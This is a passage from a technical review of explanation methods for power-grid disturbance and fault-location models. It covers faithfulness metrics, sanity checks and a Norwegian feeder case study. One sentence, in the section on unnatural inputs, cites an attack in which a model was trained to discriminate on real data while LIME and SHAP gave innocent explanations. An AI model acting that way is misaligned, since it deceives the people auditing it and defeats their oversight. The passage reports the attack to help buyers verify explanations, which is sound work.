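A lower score is better, because deleting the most important blocks first should make the probability fall early. The map on the screen scores 0.82, and the map that ranks the hiss first scores 0.17. Deleting the blocks in random order would score about 0.50 on average, so the map on the screen does worse than a random ranking.

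The insertion score reverses the experiment. It starts from a blank recording, restores the highest-scoring blocks first and measures the same area, so a high score is good. Here the map on the screen scores 0.17 and the other scores 0.82.

Monotonicity is the rank correlation between each window's score in the map and the fall in probability when only that window is blanked. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Like occlusion, monotonicity can miss redundant evidence, because blanking one window leaves the same evidence in others. A deletion curve eventually removes all of it.

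Chen and colleagues calculated all three measures on 150 recordings of their simulated disturbances, ten of each type. They compared occlusion with LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a random sample of altered recordings.

| Method | Recordings with a usable map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
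| Occlusion | 150 | 0.309 | 0.487 | 0.224 |
| KernelSHAP | 150 | 0.423 | 0.487 | 0.014 |
| LIME | 64 | 0.469 | 0.769 | 0.092 |

With a monotonicity of 0.014, the order of KernelSHAP's scores has practically no relation to how the model's output changes when a window is blanked. Part of the gap between KernelSHAP and occlusion may come from the test, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, may favour occlusion because both blank windows. KernelSHAP also had only 128 altered recordings from which to estimate scores for 40 groups of samples. More recordings might have helped, so the result is a reason to ask a supplier how many it uses rather than to reject the method.

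Occlusion's 0.224 is surprisingly low, given that the test uses nearly the same measurement that produced the map. The likely cause is the conversion to absolute values. If blanking a window raises the probability, the map gives that window a high score, while the test records the rise as a negative fall. Averaging over overlapping windows makes the ranking even less precise. A DSO checking whether a map is faithful should test the signed scores, before any rescaling for display.

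LIME has the best insertion score in the table, but that score, like its mass score, excludes the 86 maps that were blank at this sampling budget. On the remaining 64 recordings, occlusion scored 0.726, which was not statistically significantly different from LIME. Since occlusion averaged 0.487 over all 150 recordings, it must have averaged about 0.31 on the 86 that LIME left blank. LIME therefore produced maps mostly for the easy recordings, where the probability recovers after a few blocks return.

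This may happen because LIME blanks many groups at once. If nearly every altered recording is so distorted that the class probability is close to zero, the linear formula has no variation to fit, and the penalty on its coefficients sets them all to zero. Chen and colleagues do not test whether this is the cause. They also do not include a random map in the comparison, so it shows that occlusion has a better deletion score than KernelSHAP, but not whether 0.309 is a good score.

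### What to put in place of the deleted part

A fall in probability after deletion can mean that the model relied on the deleted part, or that the altered recording is unlike anything the model was trained on. Sarpong and Commey call the second case off-manifold perturbation and cite work in which it could account for all of an explanation's apparent faithfulness. Chen and colleagues delete parts of a recording by replacing them with zeros, which in a voltage wave amounts to adding an interruption.

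A better test for the meter example is to replace cycles 5 and 6 with two healthy cycles, so that the recording no longer contains a sag. If the classifier still returns "sag" with a probability of 0.93, it didn't depend on the sag, and an artificial interruption can't explain the result. A clean sine wave is a good reference for testing a claim about the disturbance, although it is a poor one for drawing a map. The inserted cycles have to match the frequency and phase of their neighbours, or the joins will look like transients.

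Another remedy is to retrain the model. In a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers delete the highest-scoring part of every training example, train a new model on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. The new model was trained on inputs with parts deleted, so unfamiliarity with such inputs cannot explain a drop in accuracy. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though computationally demanding.

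ROAR would nevertheless give the wrong answer about the noisy meter. If a map correctly highlights the hiss, the researcher deletes the hiss from the training data and trains a new model. That model learns to recognise the sag itself and is as accurate as before, so the faithful map fails the test. The engineer needs to know which information the installed classifier used, but ROAR measures which information the recordings contain.

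Unnatural inputs also make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey cite an attack in which researchers trained a model to make discriminatory decisions on real data while LIME and SHAP produced innocent explanations. The attack works because both methods query the model with unnatural inputs, which the model can treat differently from real ones. A DSO that buys a classifier should therefore be able to run its own replacements on its own recordings.

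### Random maps and randomised models

The easiest control is a random map. For a voltage recording, it should highlight as many samples as the real map, in blocks of the same length but at random positions. If the real map doesn't beat nearly all of, say, 100 random maps on the deletion score, it gives the operator no information about the model.

In the randomised-model check, the researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer or all at once, and redraws the map. The map should change a great deal, since everything the model learned has gone. In a second check, the researcher shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a model on them and looks for the same change. In the evidence Sarpong and Commey collect, two image methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed one or both of these checks, drawing much the same picture whatever the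 weights.

Integrated gradients passed both checks on images but may not pass them on voltage waves. On a noise-free recording with a clean sine wave as the reference, randomising the weights changes the size of the scores but leaves them all inside the disturbance, and engineers look at the scores' position. Sarpong and Commey treat the outcome as specific to the implementation, network and dataset, so the DSO has to run the check on its own classifier.

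The threshold for "a great deal" depends on whether the scores are signed. One of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples uses a cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. This works for signed scores, but if a supplier takes absolute values first, two unrelated maps of uniform random numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A rank correlation avoids this problem.

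A map can pass these checks and still be unfaithful, since it can change when the weights do and be wrong both times. A more demanding test is to plant a clue. The DSO adds an artificial hiss to most of the sags in a copy of its training data and trains a classifier on that copy. It then confirms that the classifier uses the hiss by checking that it labels healthy waves as sags when the hiss is added. An explanation method that highlights the sag has failed, because the DSO knows the classifier used the hiss.

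Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained models on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. In most of the training pictures, a planted clue (a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or an overall tint) matched the type of garment. They then tried to stop the models from relying on these clues. One group of training methods penalised explanations that fell outside the garment. These methods raised the share of the explanation lying on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned clues by at most 1.6 points. Training the models on the garment alone raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. Neither kind of improvement reliably made the explanations more faithful.

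This is a reason for caution about physical agreement scores, because a supplier could train a disturbance classifier so that its maps fall on the disturbance, and the mass score would rise even if the classifier went on using the hiss. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested models directly, without an explanation method, by subtracting a model's accuracy on pictures containing only the clue from its accuracy on pictures containing only the garment. If the sag classifier recognises 15% of sags after an engineer removes the hiss, and labels 90% of healthy waves with the hiss as sags, the difference is $0.15-0.90=-0.75$. This test can be used only if somebody already suspects the hiss.

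### Fault location on three test networks

In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Power Grid Fault Detection*, Bosso, Chang and colleagues (2025) used faithfulness tests with a random control to check explanations of a model that locates faults. They simulated short circuits on three standard test networks with added solar generators.

| Test network | Simulated faults | Possible locations the model can return |
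|---|---|---|
| IEEE 34-bus feeder | 26,820 | 24 |
| IEEE 123-bus feeder | 38,450 | 120 |
| 342-node low-voltage network | 31,200 | about 186 |

A bus is a point where lines meet. There are fewer locations than buses because Bosso and colleagues merged neighbouring buses, such as those within 1,000 feet of each other on the smallest feeder. They varied the type of fault, the load and the sunshine, and added 3% noise to the test data. The model, a graph neural network, receives the magnitude and angle of each phase voltage at every bus. This is a generous assumption, since few distribution networks have phasor measurements at every bus.

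The model's three layers combine measurements from up to 3, 4 and 5 lines away respectively, so the last layer's output for a bus can depend on measurements from twelve lines away. The model located faults better than three simpler models on most metrics, though a nearest-neighbour method had a slightly higher F1 score on the 123-bus feeder.

Each explanation picks out a part of the network, $S$, limited to ten lines. Let $\hat y_i$ be the location the model predicts for fault $i$, $\hat y_i^{S}$ its prediction from the highlighted part alone, and $\hat y_i^{\setminus S}$ its prediction from everything else. The two fidelity measures are

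$$\text{fid}_+=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{\setminus S}\neq\hat y_i\big],\qquad \text{fid}_-=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{S}\neq\hat y_i\big]$$

Fidelity plus is the share of predictions that change when the highlighted part of the input is removed, so it should be high. Fidelity minus is the share that change when only the highlighted part is kept, so it should be low. Both measures compare the model's new predictions with its original ones rather than with the actual faults, so fidelity can be perfect even when acting on a prediction would send the crew to the wrong village.

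The characterization score combines the two measures:

$$\text{characterization}=\frac{w_++w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{fid}_+}+\dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{fid}_-}}$$

With equal weights, a fidelity plus of 0.9 and a fidelity minus of 0.2 give a score of $1/(0.5/0.9+0.5/0.8)\approx0.85$. The score is a harmonic mean, so one bad component makes the whole score low. If fidelity minus were 0.95 instead of 0.2, the score would fall to about 0.09. Bosso and colleagues print fidelity minus as $1-\text{fid}_-$ in their tables, so that higher is better in every column.

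The researchers tested five methods that use the model's gradients: integrated gradients, saliency (the plain gradient), input times gradient, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. They also tested two methods that learn masks, GNNExplainer and GraphMask. The control was a random mask under the same conditions. Each result is an average over six samples of 1,000 faults.

Even on the 34-bus feeder, most of the gradient methods did no better than the random mask. Integrated gradients was the exception, and had the best results on both the 34-bus and 123-bus feeders. These results also show that passing the randomised-model check guarantees little. Saliency and input times gradient both pass it on images, but at least one of them must be among the methods that failed to beat random masks here.

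On the 34-bus feeder, GNNExplainer and GraphMask were better than most gradient methods at finding a part of the network sufficient to reproduce the prediction, but they had the lowest fidelity plus. Bosso and colleagues conclude that mask methods struggle to find what is uniquely necessary. Another possible explanation is that no part of the network is uniquely necessary. A short circuit lowers the voltage at many buses, so the model can still predict the same location from the rest of the feeder after ten lines are removed. Low fidelity plus would then correctly reflect redundant evidence, which is desirable for a dispatcher.

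Explanations were generally less sufficient on the two larger networks, which Bosso and colleagues attribute to their complexity and larger number of locations. The fixed limit of ten lines probably contributed. Ten lines are 30% of the 33 connections in a 34-bus radial feeder, but about 8% of those in the 123-bus feeder and less than 3% of those in the 390-bus low-voltage network. Repeating the test with the same percentage of lines on every network would separate the two possible causes.

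The masks also set voltages to zero, which in these data marks a phase that a bus does not have. Masking phase 3 at a three-phase bus therefore gives the model data for a feeder where that bus has only two phases. The random control partly corrects for this, because random masks introduce the same error. This is the best reason to use a control, since without one a model that is sensitive to such errors would give every explanation a high fidelity plus.

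### Stability across retrained and sampled models

A faithful map describes one trained model, and DSOs retrain their models. After retraining, a model may give an old event the same label while the map highlights the healthy cycles instead of the sag. An analyst who had learned to read the old maps would then have to learn to read the new ones.

Researchers can study this by drawing the map for many versions of a model. In their companion study, Chen and colleagues call the result an explanation distribution and separate two sources of variation. If $R$ is the score of one moment in the recording, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\xi$ the random choices made by a method such as LIME, then

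$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E_\xi[R\mid\theta]\big)+\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R\mid\theta)\big]$$

The term with the variance outside measures the variation between models, and the term with the average outside measures the variation between runs of the explanation method on one model. For example, LIME might give cycle 4 scores of 0.50 and 0.54 in two runs on one network, and 0.20 and 0.24 in two runs on a retrained one. The averages, 0.52 and 0.22, have a variance of 0.0225, while the variance within each network is only 0.0004. More LIME samples would hardly reduce the total variance, because 98% of it comes from retraining.

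The DSO needs several LIME runs per network to make this separation. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per network, which gives only the total.

Training many networks is slow, so the larger study of disturbance classifiers samples network weights instead. Its Laplace approximation puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, wide in the directions where a change barely affects the fit to the training data. The study draws 100 sets of weights from this distribution and makes an occlusion map for each. One version varies all 164,464 weights, and another only the 2,064 in the last layer. In an illustration with 500 samples, every sampled network correctly labelled the same oscillatory transient, but the maps formed five clusters. Maps in the tightest cluster concentrated on the transient, and in the other clusters the emphasis moved progressively away from it.

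The conservative map that Chen and colleagues used in their noise test is the fifth percentile of these maps at each moment. It was less faithful to the installed classifier than a single occlusion map. Its deletion score was worse by 0.017 and its monotonicity by 0.098, and both differences were statistically significant. The fifth percentile can come from a different network at each moment, so the resulting map may not describe any one network, which would explain the loss. An operator who wants to know why the installed classifier raised an alarm needs the map for that classifier, with the spread shown beside it as a separate figure.

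Stability to small changes in the input is easier to measure. Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map that any input change up to a chosen size can cause. The DSO can approximate it by adding noise the size of the meter's error to the input. It should never report this figure alone, because a map that highlights the middle of every recording, regardless of what the model does, is perfectly stable.

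### Why a wide spread is a weak warning

An operator might take disagreement among the sampled networks as a sign that a recording is unlike the training data. Chen and colleagues tested this on 104 windows from 26 field recordings, with their simulated test signals as the familiar group. They measured disagreement as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the maps, averaged over the recording.

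They compared the spread with predictive entropy, which needs no explanation. If $\bar p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, averaged over the sampled networks, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

It is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when all the classes are equally likely. The AUROC is the chance that a random field window has a higher value than a random simulated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

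| Source of the maps | AUROC of predictive entropy | AUROC of explanation spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full-network sampling | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Last-layer sampling (three variants) | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.69 |
| Five separately trained networks | 1.00 | 0.73 |

For the full-network variant, the 95% interval for the AUROC of the spread across maps runs from 0.49 to 0.59, so the spread may be no better than chance as a warning. When the researchers changed the grid frequency to 52 Hz, its AUROC was 0.34, so the maps tended to agree more on the unfamiliar signals. Entropy from a single ordinary network, without sampling, had an AUROC of 0.99 on the field windows.

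The spread has little room to increase. Each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the full-network spread already averaged 0.83 on clean simulated signals, nearly all of which the classifier labels correctly. It averaged 0.93 at a noise level of 10 dB, where about 15% of labels were correct. The rescaling probably makes this worse by magnifying trivial differences in nearly flat maps.

Entropy is not yet a usable warning either. It separated field recordings from simulated ones so well that an alarm based on it might go off for almost everything a DSO records. Operators need a signal that separates wrong labels from right ones among field recordings, and this experiment does not test whether entropy can do that.

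### Computing time

The sampling variants differ greatly in computing time. On eight cores of a server processor, one explanation took 27.7 seconds with full-network sampling and about 0.11 seconds with last-layer sampling, both with 100 sampled networks. Ordinary occlusion took 0.125 seconds, LIME 0.226, KernelSHAP 0.239 and the five separately trained networks 0.585.

Each explanation needs the original recording and 73 blanked copies, which makes 7,400 evaluations for 100 networks. Full-network sampling runs the whole network for each evaluation. Last-layer sampling changes only the last layer, so the software runs the 74 recordings through the earlier layers once and reuses the results. A DSO prepares the sampling once per classifier. This preparation took about an hour for the full network and between 25 seconds and six and a half minutes for the last layer.

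A dispatcher with four minutes could wait 27.7 seconds for a full-network map, but this would use more than a tenth of the available time. For an analyst with 500 events to review, full-network maps would take almost four hours and last-layer maps less than a minute. Chen and colleagues timed only five flicker recordings, and a monitoring device in a substation is likely to be slower than their server.

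For Bosso and colleagues' fault-location model, most gradient methods were faster than the two mask methods. Integrated gradients gave the best explanations on the two feeders but took slightly longer than the other gradient methods.

### When faithfulness criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that reasonable criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Its example has four inputs, which could be the readings of four meters. The model's output, rescaled to a probability, is 1.00 when all four are present. Removing only meter 1 lowers the output by 0.60, and removing only meter 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05 respectively.

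The study compares three maps on three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts and the change that occurs, here when one meter is removed. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the map's two highest-scoring meters remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when only those two are removed.

| Map (scores of meters 1 to 4) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
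|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B: 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C: 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each map is the best on one criterion. Map A is what occlusion would produce by removing one meter at a time, so its predictions of single removals are perfect. It comes last on the other two criteria because the output with only meters 1 and 2 is just 0.05.

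Insertion and deletion tests also gave different results for real explanation methods on the disturbance recordings. KernelSHAP matched occlusion on insertion but was clearly worse on deletion. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study in which several faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, so a method ranked highest on one measure was often ranked lowest on another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements come from different interpretations of the map, not from errors in measuring one quantity. A map is a list of scores, and it can be true or false only once someone decides what the scores mean. They could mean "the output depends on these meters" or "these meters are enough to produce the output", and either claim can be true without the other. The evaluator therefore has to choose which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine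 the results, and has to justify those choices by how the explanation will be used.

I find this more persuasive as a rule for buyers than as a defence of every existing measure. Buyers should establish what is being claimed before they look at scores.

 A DSO's choice might look like this:

| What the operator wants to conclude | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| An analyst suspects a faulty meter: "without this reading, the label would have been different" | Deletion or fidelity plus, with a realistic replacement for the reading |
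| A dispatcher has time to confirm two readings: "these are enough to support the predicted location" | Insertion or fidelity minus |
| A planner compares remedies: "changing this input would lower the risk score by this much" | Infidelity, with changes that could really happen |
| An engineer accepts a new classifier: "these maps show what it has learned" | A randomised model and a planted clue |

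Shapley values can divide up a cable's risk score correctly and still be a poor guide for a planner who wants to know which single change would lower it most. The following example is adapted from one that Shanklin and colleagues take from credit scoring. Suppose moisture and overloading together raise the score by 4 points but neither raises it alone, while age and past faults independently add 3 and 2.5 points. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving moisture and overloading 2 points each, so a list of the two main reasons names age and past faults. Yet ending the overloading would lower the score by 4 points, more than changing either listed factor would.

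Because the criteria can disagree, a supplier that runs several tests can nearly always find a flattering result to publish. The DSO should therefore name the test, the replacement value and the pass mark in its tender. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers most of what the supplier should report, including the exact output explained, the grouping of inputs, the reference, the sampling budget and random seeds, the result of a randomisation check, and at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. For disturbance and fault models, the DSO should also ask for the score of a random map and separate results for each type of event. An explanation written in sentences needs further checks because its wording can add claims that no attribution score supports.

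## Checking whether an explained prediction reveals the cause of a fault

In the cable example, ending the overloading would lower the model's risk score by 4 points, but it might not make the cable any less likely to fail. Overloaded cables may have failed more often in the past only because the same careless contractor had jointed most of them. Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only how the model would respond to a change, but a planner who wants to prevent a fault needs to know how the grid would respond.

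### Explaining a prediction and explaining a fault

Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, contrast what SHAP and LIME explain, which is the model's prediction relative to a baseline, with what someone who plans to act needs to know. That is the effect of the action:

$$\mathbb E\big[Y(a_1)-Y(a_0)\mid X=x\big]$$

Here $Y(a_1)$ is what happens on the grid if the DSO acts, say by trimming the trees along a feeder, and $Y(a_0)$ is what happens if it doesn't. The average covers feeders that share the characteristics $x$. Nobody can observe both outcomes on one feeder at the same time, so to estimate the effect from records, the DSO has to assume, among other things, that trimmed and untrimmed feeders with the same $x$ were otherwise comparable.

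An input can predict faults because it stands in for a cause, because it shares a cause with the fault, or because the fault produces it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* calls the current in phase A "the most important thing that affects the result", based on its SHAP scores. That may be true of the classifier's result, but on the grid the short circuit raises the current, so the high current is an effect of the fault.

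Models that an engineer can read have the same problem. Suppose a meter's flicker reading rises for two unrelated reasons, machines running at a factory and a loose connector that is about to fail:

$$\text{flicker}=0.3+0.5A+0.4D$$

$A$ is the factory's activity, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is 1 if the connector is loose. A linear model that has to detect the loose connector from the other two quantities will learn

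$$D=2.5\,\text{flicker}-1.25A-0.75$$

The model uses activity only to subtract the machines' share of the flicker, but because the weight on activity is large and negative, a planner might conclude that running the machines harder protects the connector. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example in which Shapley values make a large breakfast appear to lower the chance of diabetes, because breakfast is another explanation for a high glucose reading. Their modified Shapley values give breakfast no importance, but someone must first supply a causal diagram.

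### A feeder in Arctic Norway

Arva, a DSO in northern Norway, has a 22 kV feeder about 60 km long on the island of Senja. It is the only line that can supply the fish-processing plants at its northern end, where a voltage dip lasting seconds can stop production for 40 minutes to an hour.

In *Uncovering contributing factors to interruptions in the power grid*, Eikeland, Bianchi and colleagues (2021) searched for causes in hourly records from 2020. Their classifier predicted 57% of failures. They interpreted the variables that best explained its results, mainly wind speed and industrial activity, as the driving factors. They did not know where on the feeder the failures began, so they used weather data from exposed stretches above 300 metres with long spans between poles, where they assumed failures were likely.

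Arva then installed meters that record every minute. *Detecting and interpreting faults in vulnerable power grids with machine learning* (Eikeland, Chiesa and colleagues, 2021) compares 90 "faults" collected between 19 February and 30 April 2021 with 1,647 normal samples, taken one per hour. The faults were voltage drops of at least 10%, so they were dips and not necessarily short circuits on the feeder.

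Each sample has twelve variables. Six describe the weather: gust speed, wind direction, temperature, pressure, humidity and precipitation. The other six come from the largest plant's meter: flicker, the lowest power factor, and changes in frequency, voltage imbalance, active power and reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and the machines without doing useful work, and a large amount of it lowers the power factor.

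The researchers compared several classifiers in five rounds, each time training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. The test sets contained an average of 18 dips and 330 normal samples. The table's last row and last column are calculated from these counts.

| | Dips detected | False alarms | Reported weighted F1 | Weighted F1 from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 14 | 45 | 0.803 | 0.89 |
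| Ridge classifier (linear) | 14 | 57 | 0.785 | 0.87 |
| A rule that never predicts a dip | 0 | 0 | – | 0.92 |

The weighted F1 averages the scores for dips and normal samples in proportion to their numbers, and 95% of the samples are normal. A rule that never raises an alarm therefore gets a higher weighted F1 than both models. For dips alone, the F1 is only 0.36 for the network and 0.31 for the ridge classifier. The reported scores are also lower than the counts imply, by more than rounding can explain.

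Eikeland and colleagues make two doubtful inferences. They reason that high accuracy would show a strong relationship between the variables and the dips, and that interpreting the classifier would then help reveal the main causes.

### How flicker, wind and power factor came to stand out

To explain single dips, the researchers applied integrated gradients to the network and tried three reference inputs. The network confidently classified an all-zero reference as normal, and they argued that a zero can be informative, since dips are less likely without wind. Random references also tended to produce a confident classification, as either dip or normal. They chose a weighted average of the dip and normal samples because it gave each class a probability of about 0.5.

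With this reference, the attributions explain how a recording differs from a mixture of dips and normal hours that the network does not clearly classify as either. For dip 227, they account for a rise in probability from about 0.5 to 0.95. A planner would more likely ask why the voltage dipped that afternoon and not on an ordinary working afternoon. A reference made from ordinary working hours would fit that question better, even if the network confidently classified it as normal, and the ranking of the variables might change.

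The researchers examined the five dips that the network was most confident about. For dip 227, the attributions highlighted high flicker and a low power factor. For dip 52, they highlighted strong gusts and a low power factor, and for dip 304, a large change in reactive power. The linear models had given most weight to gusts and flicker. Eikeland and colleagues argue that averaging over all the dips hides patterns that occur in only a few, and that the individual attributions give "deeper insights about the true causes underlying specific faults".

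The physical interpretation is reasonable. A plant with a low power factor draws more current for the same useful power, which lowers the voltage at the end of a long line, and gusts can make conductors touch. But changes in frequency received negative scores for dips 52 and 140, and it is implausible that they protected the feeder. The network may have used frequency in the way the linear model above used factory activity. The five dips also come from only two afternoons. Three occurred within 90 minutes on 1 March, and the other two were a minute apart on 24 March.

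### A battery to switch on before a dip

The study describes a large battery that Arva was installing, which "should be activated right before an incoming power fault". Arva (2021) had just ordered two batteries and reported that the larger could supply the whole village of Husøy, including its fish plant, for about an hour.

How the dispatcher should use the battery depends on the cause. If the plant's own machines pull the voltage down when they start, the battery can supply the extra power. If conductors touch in the wind 30 km away, the battery may have to disconnect the village from the feeder and supply it alone. An attribution that wrongly pointed to flicker could lead the dispatcher to prepare for the wrong event.

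The number of false alarms is a more immediate obstacle. In the average test part, 14 of 59 alarms were right, a precision of 24%. Since the normal samples are an hour apart, this is roughly what Arva could expect from running the network once an hour, but only if the network recognises a dip up to an hour ahead as well as it does one minute ahead. The study tested only the one-minute warning. If Arva ran the network every minute, there would be 60 times as many normal samples:

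$$\frac{14}{14+60\times45}\approx0.005$$

Precision would be about 0.5%, with one correct alarm and nearly 200 false ones on an average day.

### Related samples in the training and test data

Even these figures may be too favourable. Eikeland and colleagues shuffled the samples before splitting them, so dips from the same afternoon could end up on both sides of the split. If an afternoon had three dips and one was in the test set, there was about a 96% chance that at least one of the others was available for training or tuning.

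The dips were clustered. The network detected 13 dips in the test set that the study lists. Twelve of these fell on four dates, and they included two pairs a minute apart. The researchers describe the dips as apparently uniformly distributed over time, which is hard to reconcile with the list.

The network could easily exploit this overlap through the weather data. The six weather variables are hourly, so all dips within the same hour have identical values, which together work almost like a timestamp. If the training data contained a dip at 14:20 on 1 March, the network could recognise the same weather at 14:12 and predict a dip without having learned anything general about wind. A faithful attribution might then highlight the gusts, and an engineer would find the explanation sensible even though the network had only memorised that hour's weather.

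The weather values also come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather using observations. A live system would have only a forecast.

Flicker may be a result of dips as well as a warning of them. Each flicker reading summarises ten minutes of voltage, and a dip is a large voltage change. When two dips are a minute apart, the reading before the second can already include the first. If the ten-minute windows follow fixed clock times, a reading might include the very dip the network is meant to predict. In either case, flicker would predict dips very well even though reducing it would not prevent any.

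The size of a deviation cannot establish what caused a fault. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a study of how to trace failures in complex systems, points out that a downstream symptom can shift further from normal than one of the actual causes.

### Checks that would support a cause

Arva could first train the network on data from February and March and test it on April, keeping each cluster of dips entirely in one set or the other. It should also compare the network with a rule that raises an alarm whenever there has been a dip in the past hour. Eikeland and colleagues cite a study of 49 Norwegian measuring sites in which the time since the last fault strongly affected the chance of another. If the simple rule does as well as the network, the network may have learned little more than that dips come in clusters. Passing these tests would show that a relationship lasts, but not that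 it is causal.

Inspection can provide more direct evidence. The researchers manually inspected five dips that every model missed in one test set. One was an empty measurement, and two were faults between one phase and earth, visible in the phase voltages. Another lasted 200 seconds, compared with the usual 25 to 30. The researchers suggest that vegetation or an animal touching the line might have caused the fifth. Attribution could not have identified a tree as the cause, because none of the twelve inputs measures trees.

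The dips that the network detected should be checked in the same way. Conductors that have touched may have burn marks, and a machine that causes a dip should draw sharply more current as the voltage falls. Whoever inspects the line or reads the recordings should do so before seeing the attributions.

Arva could also compare matched periods. In an invented example covering 1,000 hours, dips occur in 10% of the hours when the plant is running and 2% of the hours when it is idle, regardless of flicker.

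| | Hours with high flicker | of which with a dip | Hours with low flicker | of which with a dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant running | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Plant idle | 50 | 1 (2%) | 450 | 9 (2%) |
| All hours | 450 | 41 (9.1%) | 550 | 19 (3.5%) |

Over all hours, dips are 2.6 times as common when flicker is high. Among hours with the plant in the same state, dips are equally common whether flicker is high or low. On the real feeder, Arva would also need to match hours by wind, temperature, time of day and time since the last dip. Matching works only for conditions that somebody has measured. *Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) shows that leaving out an input that affects several parts of a grid produces false links between those parts, and recommends adding the missing measurement before drawing causal conclusions.

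A trial is the most convincing check. The plant could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to start its large machines one at a time or as usual. If dips normally occur on 20% of days and staggered starts halve that, the trial would need about 200 days of each kind, more than a year in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would answer the planner's question directly, because it could show that staggered starts prevent dips even if nobody worked out which electrical quantity was responsible.

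### Attributions as hypotheses

Attributions can still be useful to a DSO that does not know where to look. Arva had a 60 km feeder, 978 poles and many unexplained dips. An attribution to a low power factor gives an engineer something specific to examine, such as the plant's equipment for compensating reactive power. Checking it takes little effort, and a wrong lead wastes only the visit. The linear models' emphasis on wind and flicker also matched what Arva and its customers had noticed, which was that faults were more frequent in strong wind and when the plants ran at full load.

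That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the variables together with Arva. Wind and industrial activity were already suspected causes before the network was trained. And if each dip has its own explanation, an engineer can think of a physical reason for almost any of them. I think the defence holds as long as the DSO records what each attribution suggests before the inspection, counts how often the inspection confirms it, and compares that rate with the rate for leads that an experienced engineer chooses without the model.

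### What happened on Senja

Arva installed the batteries in November 2021. *Batterier i kraftnettet* (Johnsen, Heiene and Tveten, 2026), a fact sheet from Norway's energy regulator, reports that the batteries regulate voltage well in combination with local generation. During the storm Ingunn in early 2024, the batteries ran the local grid as an island several times. NIB's *Senja's smart power leads the way* (2022) lists their purposes as stabilising the grid, reducing peaks in demand and island operation. *Analyzing the Impact of Peak-Shaving on Load Reduction* (Kournoutis, 2023) simulates using the Husøy battery to reduce peaks. None of these accounts mentions a battery that switches on because a model has predicted a voltage dip. Controls that react to the measured voltage do not need such a prediction.

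There is also no sign that anyone tested whether flicker or power factor caused the dips. Eikeland (2023) included the feeder study in a doctoral thesis and still described the work as identifying causes, but the later papers in the thesis are about wind-power forecasts and heat storage.

*KVU Nord-Senja* (Nordhagen, 2024), a presentation for Arva, still listed long radial lines and many faults among northern Senja's problems. A before-and-after comparison would reveal little about the batteries' effect, because Arva had also adjusted the voltage regulators in local power stations, and ordinary demand on one of the area's radial lines had grown by 43% between 2020 and 2024.

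### Causal claims in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on fault prediction differ in how they treat causes, and some use the word "prediction" misleadingly. *ProDER* (Efatinasab, Susto and colleagues, 2025) uses "fault prediction" to mean identifying the type and zone of simulated faults, so its model neither forecasts faults nor explains why they happen.

Other studies describe mere predictors in causal language. *Risk Assessment of Distribution Networks Considering Climate Change and Vegetation Management Impacts* (2025) fits a logistic regression and calls wind speed, snowstorms and a satellite measure of vegetation "key factors influencing outages". It also reports that vegetation density can moderate the effect of high winds. This may be because the DSO trims more often where vegetation is dense, but a planner might conclude that trees shelter the line. *Evaluating Large Language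 Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026) puts the causal claim in its prompt, which asks for the probability that the weather "will cause" many outages, along with a short reason.

The SHAP results in *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) show why such wording is risky. In one model, population density accounts for 28% of total importance and the highest-ranked wind variable for 12%. That makes sense for a forecast, since a storm can cut off more customers where more people live, but a DSO can't use it to work out what to repair.

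*Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) keeps its claims closer to what its data can support. Faults on individual circuits proved extremely hard to predict in early experiments, so the study forecasts faults for whole districts. In severe weather, high district totals came from many circuits with a few faults each rather than from a few vulnerable circuits. The study also tests its forecasts using archived weather forecasts, the kind of information a DSO would have had at the time.

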